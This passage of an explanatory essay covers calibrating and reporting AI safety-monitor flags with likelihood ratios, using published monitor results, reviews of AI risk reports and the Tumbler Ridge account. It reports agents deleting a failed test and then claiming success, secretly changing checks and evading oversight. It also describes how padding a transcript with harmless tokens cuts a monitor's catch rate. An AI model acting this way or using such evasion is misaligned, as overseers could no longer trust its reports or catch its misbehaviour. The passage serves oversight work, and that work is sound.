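| Calibration data | 2,000 harmless transcripts and 100 staged ones |
| Validation data | The same numbers again, from other users and other staged tasks |
| Cllr | 0.56, with no visible bias on the Tippett plot |
| LR | 40 (95% interval 27 to 59) |
| Range of LRs in validation | 0.19 to 40 |
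| Abstention | Not due; required above 120,000 tokens or for any other agent model |
| Base rate | 1 in 5,000, but plausibly anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| Probability of misbehaviour | 0.8% (0.2% to 2% across those base rates) |

Cllr would not have revealed the wrong calibration, because on the same agent transcripts the LRs from chats have a Cllr of 0.75, which is worse than 0.56 but still below the consensus threshold of 1. The test size is a clearer warning. Even if none of the 2,000 harmless agent transcripts had reached the top band, they would have supported an LR of only about 400, which is far below 3,000.

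If the colleague had not collected any agent transcripts, the LR field should have read "not available", because both 3,000 and a default of 1 would have been guesses.

Morrison and colleagues also want practitioners to give their own opinion on whether they see signs of miscalibration, whether the system provides useful information, and whether the validation results support the likelihood ratio in the case. Software can fill in most of the table, but a named person should answer these three questions.

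The base rate depends heavily on what counts as misbehaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading oversight in about 2% of them and of overstating success in another 2% or so. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests. At a base rate of 2%, an LR of 40 gives a probability of 45% instead of 0.8%. However, a team that adopted the broader definition would have to recalibrate the probe, because the 100 staged cases contain only switched-off checks.

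The last field should list the result's limitations. The score does not show which action was wrong or whether the agent intended to deceive anyone. The 60% catch rate comes from staged cases, and if only 15% of natural misbehaviour scored this high, the likelihood ratio would be 10. No agent in the tests was trying to evade the probe.

### The same verdict for three readers

The engineer who owns the test suite needs to know what to do next:

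> The monitor flagged last night's session. Only about 1 in 125 sessions with a score like this involves a hidden change to a check, so this is probably a false alarm. Before you merge the changes, please compare the list of tests from before the session with the list from after it. The agent can keep running.

A safety reviewer needs the parts of the calculation, in order to combine them with other evidence:

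> This session scored 0.97. That score has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 40 (27 to 59) for a concealed, unauthorised change to a check, compared with harmless sessions of the same agent. At a base rate of 1 in 5,000, the probability of such a change is 0.8%. If the language-model judge has also flagged the session, the combined LR should come from the joint calibration table instead of from multiplying the two LRs. The review should start with the tool calls that edited test files.

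An outside authority, such as a regulator, may know nothing about the monitor and has no easy way to ask:

> In 100,000 sessions, we would expect about 1,500 scores this high. About 12 of those sessions would involve a concealed change to a check, and the rest would be false alarms. The score alone therefore does not establish that the system misbehaved. We measured the detection rate on staged cases, so the true number of concealed changes among these sessions could be lower than 12. An employee has read the whole transcript, and we attach the findings and the full validation document.

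The regulator's version puts the LR in the attachment because hardly any participants in the experiments described earlier used one correctly, even after an explanation. A regulator who mistook an LR of 40 for the final odds would think the agent was almost certainly guilty.

Verbal scales have their own problems. Someone might describe an LR of 40 as "moderate support", which many readers would probably take to mean much more than 0.8%. Readers may also take weak support for a proposition as evidence against it. Experts also choose different words for the same evidence, as the two analysts in the mock voice case did.

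A reader given an error rate of 1.5% may commit the prosecutor's fallacy and conclude that the agent is 98.5% likely to be guilty. The regulator's version makes that mistake harder because it states the expected number of cases, including the 1,500 false alarms. A company should still test its own wording. It could give each version to 50 colleagues, ask how likely misbehaviour is, and keep the version that gets the most answers close to 0.8%.

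### What companies publish about their monitors

AI companies now publish much of the material for such a report, but they rarely put it together. Cunningham and colleagues' 2025 paper on probes describes its test sets in fair detail. About 4,000 of the harmful prompts were disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, and another 2,500 came from human testers who had gotten the model to give a harmful reply. The harmless prompts included many borderline ones, so the researchers expect far fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. That warning is useful, but because the test prompts differ from ordinary traffic, a reader cannot use the published curves to calculate a likelihood ratio for a real user.

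Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview gives both its monitor's catch rates and the share of real traffic flagged. The monitor is another Claude model that examines what Mythos Preview does inside the company. It flagged about 1% of internal traffic, which approximates the false-positive rate if misbehaviour is rare. Dividing the catch rates by that 1% gives rough likelihood ratios, which Anthropic does not report.

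| Test | Flagged | LR of a flag | LR of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | 87% | 87 | 0.13 |
| Same, after 200,000 harmless tokens | 63% | 63 | 0.37 |
| Same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% | 32 | 0.69 |
| Best attack found by a human tester | about 0% | about 0 | about 1 |

The benchmark has only 20 hard cases. Anthropic points out that the third test is less realistic because the monitor normally runs many times during a transcript. The 1% is also an average over all internal traffic. If long harmless transcripts trigger more flags, as in the invented case, the LRs in the second and third rows are too high. A table of false alarms by transcript length would show whether this happens.

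A second stage discards 95% of the flags before researchers see any. To test it, Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and the second stage kept four. If the true retention rate is 80%, surviving this stage multiplies the LR by 16 (0.8 divided by 0.05). But with only five cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%, which puts the factor between about 6 and 20. In real use, this stage failed to pass on two incidents in which the model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how many real cases the new ones discard.

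These rates don't apply to transcripts that never reach the monitor, so the invented report has a field for coverage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search found three but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, one of which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

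Sometimes a monitor's flags are never logged. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged chats. A later scan of the raw transcripts flagged 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Anyone who had checked only the logs would have found no flags and might have concluded that the chats were safe.

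### METR's reading of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from eight main claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. It calls some dangers "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and calls the company's safeguards "likely" or "somewhat likely" to limit others. Readers can interpret such phrases differently. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi rejects one of the claims but concedes that "somewhat likely" is "not that likely". Zvi also doubts that the company's monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, because Anthropic found the break-ins only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search.

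The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made METR think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

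The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report and call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about an earlier model, Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials, and METR found the evidence generally clear. A reviewer with only a document can test its reasoning but cannot relabel a sample of transcripts or count false alarms. If the document gives false-positive rates, sample sizes and mismatches, the reviewer can at least calculate how strong the evidence from each flag or pass is, which is impossible with only a phrase such as "somewhat likely".

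### The Tumbler Ridge account

Flags on users raise the harder question of when to tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI later told Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had considered a ban and a police referral. They banned the account but found no credible and imminent planning. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the company's threshold for a referral was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

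On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police afterwards. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, notes that the user kept using ChatGPT through other accounts after the ban. The law firm Edelson, retelling a Wall Street Journal report in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, says about a dozen OpenAI employees had reviewed the original activity and some had wanted to call the police.

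A calibrated report would have separated whether a user violated the policy on violent content from whether that user would soon attack somebody. A company can measure how well its system detects violations, but no company is likely to have enough known attackers among its users to calibrate a monitor for attacks. The report should probably have marked the second question "not available", so that the reviewers knew they were relying on their own judgement to answer it.

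Suppose a company could make a rough estimate anyway. Of 100 million users, 10 are planning an attack, and detection followed by review flags all 10 and 1 in 10,000 of the others. The LR is 10,000, but the company would report about 10,000 harmless people to find 10 attackers, and each person reported would have a 0.1% chance of being an attacker. Many companies would hesitate to report people on that basis. The police may have information that the company lacks, though. If their records put one of these people in a group 100 times as likely to attack as the average user, the same LR gives a probability of about 9%, provided that the chats and the records are independent evidence. Police therefore need the LR as well as the company's own probability, so they can substitute a better prior. A regulator with no information of its own has less use for the LR.

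Keeping the evidence separate from the threshold would also have helped afterwards. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that OpenAI would refer the same messages under its new protocol, which changed the criteria for a referral. In March, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that the minister wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. If each record contains an LR and the reviewer's reasons, software can sort a year of flags by the new criteria and show people the strongest first. If it contains only "banned, not referred", somebody has to review the messages again.

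A better report might not have prevented the killings. Reviewers given a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.1% might have made the same decision, and the outcome alone doesn't show that they misjudged the evidence, because a 0.1% risk occasionally comes true. Lowering the threshold for referral would also mean reporting more innocent people to the police. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) favours openness about how companies handle such cases over more referrals. Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols by April and was writing a report on them, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The most useful figures it could obtain would be how many accounts OpenAI flags, bans and refers to the police, and how many of those referrals the police consider worthwhile.

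### Full reports or short flags?

Writing a full report on every flag would cost too much. If the report above took an analyst two hours, it would cost \$100 at the pay rate implied by the earlier \$5 reviews. Every 100,000 sessions produce 1,500 top-band flags, so reporting on all of them would take 3,000 hours and cost \$150,000, and only about 12 of the flags would be real cases. Whichever format the company chooses, it also needs to check the labels of the 4,000 harmless transcripts used for calibration and validation, which would take 400 hours and cost \$20,000 at six minutes each.

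For most flags, it makes more sense to put the shared material in a standing validation document and attach a short record to each case. The record needs the LR, the base rate, the version of the document and confirmation that the case falls within the tested conditions, all of which software can supply. This resembles the anticipatory validation that the consensus allows, in which a forensic practitioner judges whether an existing validation report fits the new case. Here, software has to decide that by applying a rule.

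A standing document goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier for some of its training environments, another version still to come, and an expansion of offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Each such change can alter the false-positive rate or the population. The software should therefore withhold the LR whenever the document does not cover the monitor version, agent model or transcript length. The software will abstain more often after every update, which gives the developer a reason to validate each update before releasing it.

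Publishing the document helps attackers, because it lists the conditions under which the monitor is weak. Anthropic withholds details of its monitor's vulnerabilities and admits that its defences rely significantly on obscurity. A company can reasonably publish a shorter version, but METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing withheld examples. An outside reviewer should therefore read both versions and say publicly whether the shorter one gives a fair impression.

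Full reports are still worth writing when the consequences are serious, such as a permanent ban, a police referral or a decision to withdraw a model. If 20 of the 1,500 flags reach that point after an ordinary review, their full reports cost \$2,000.
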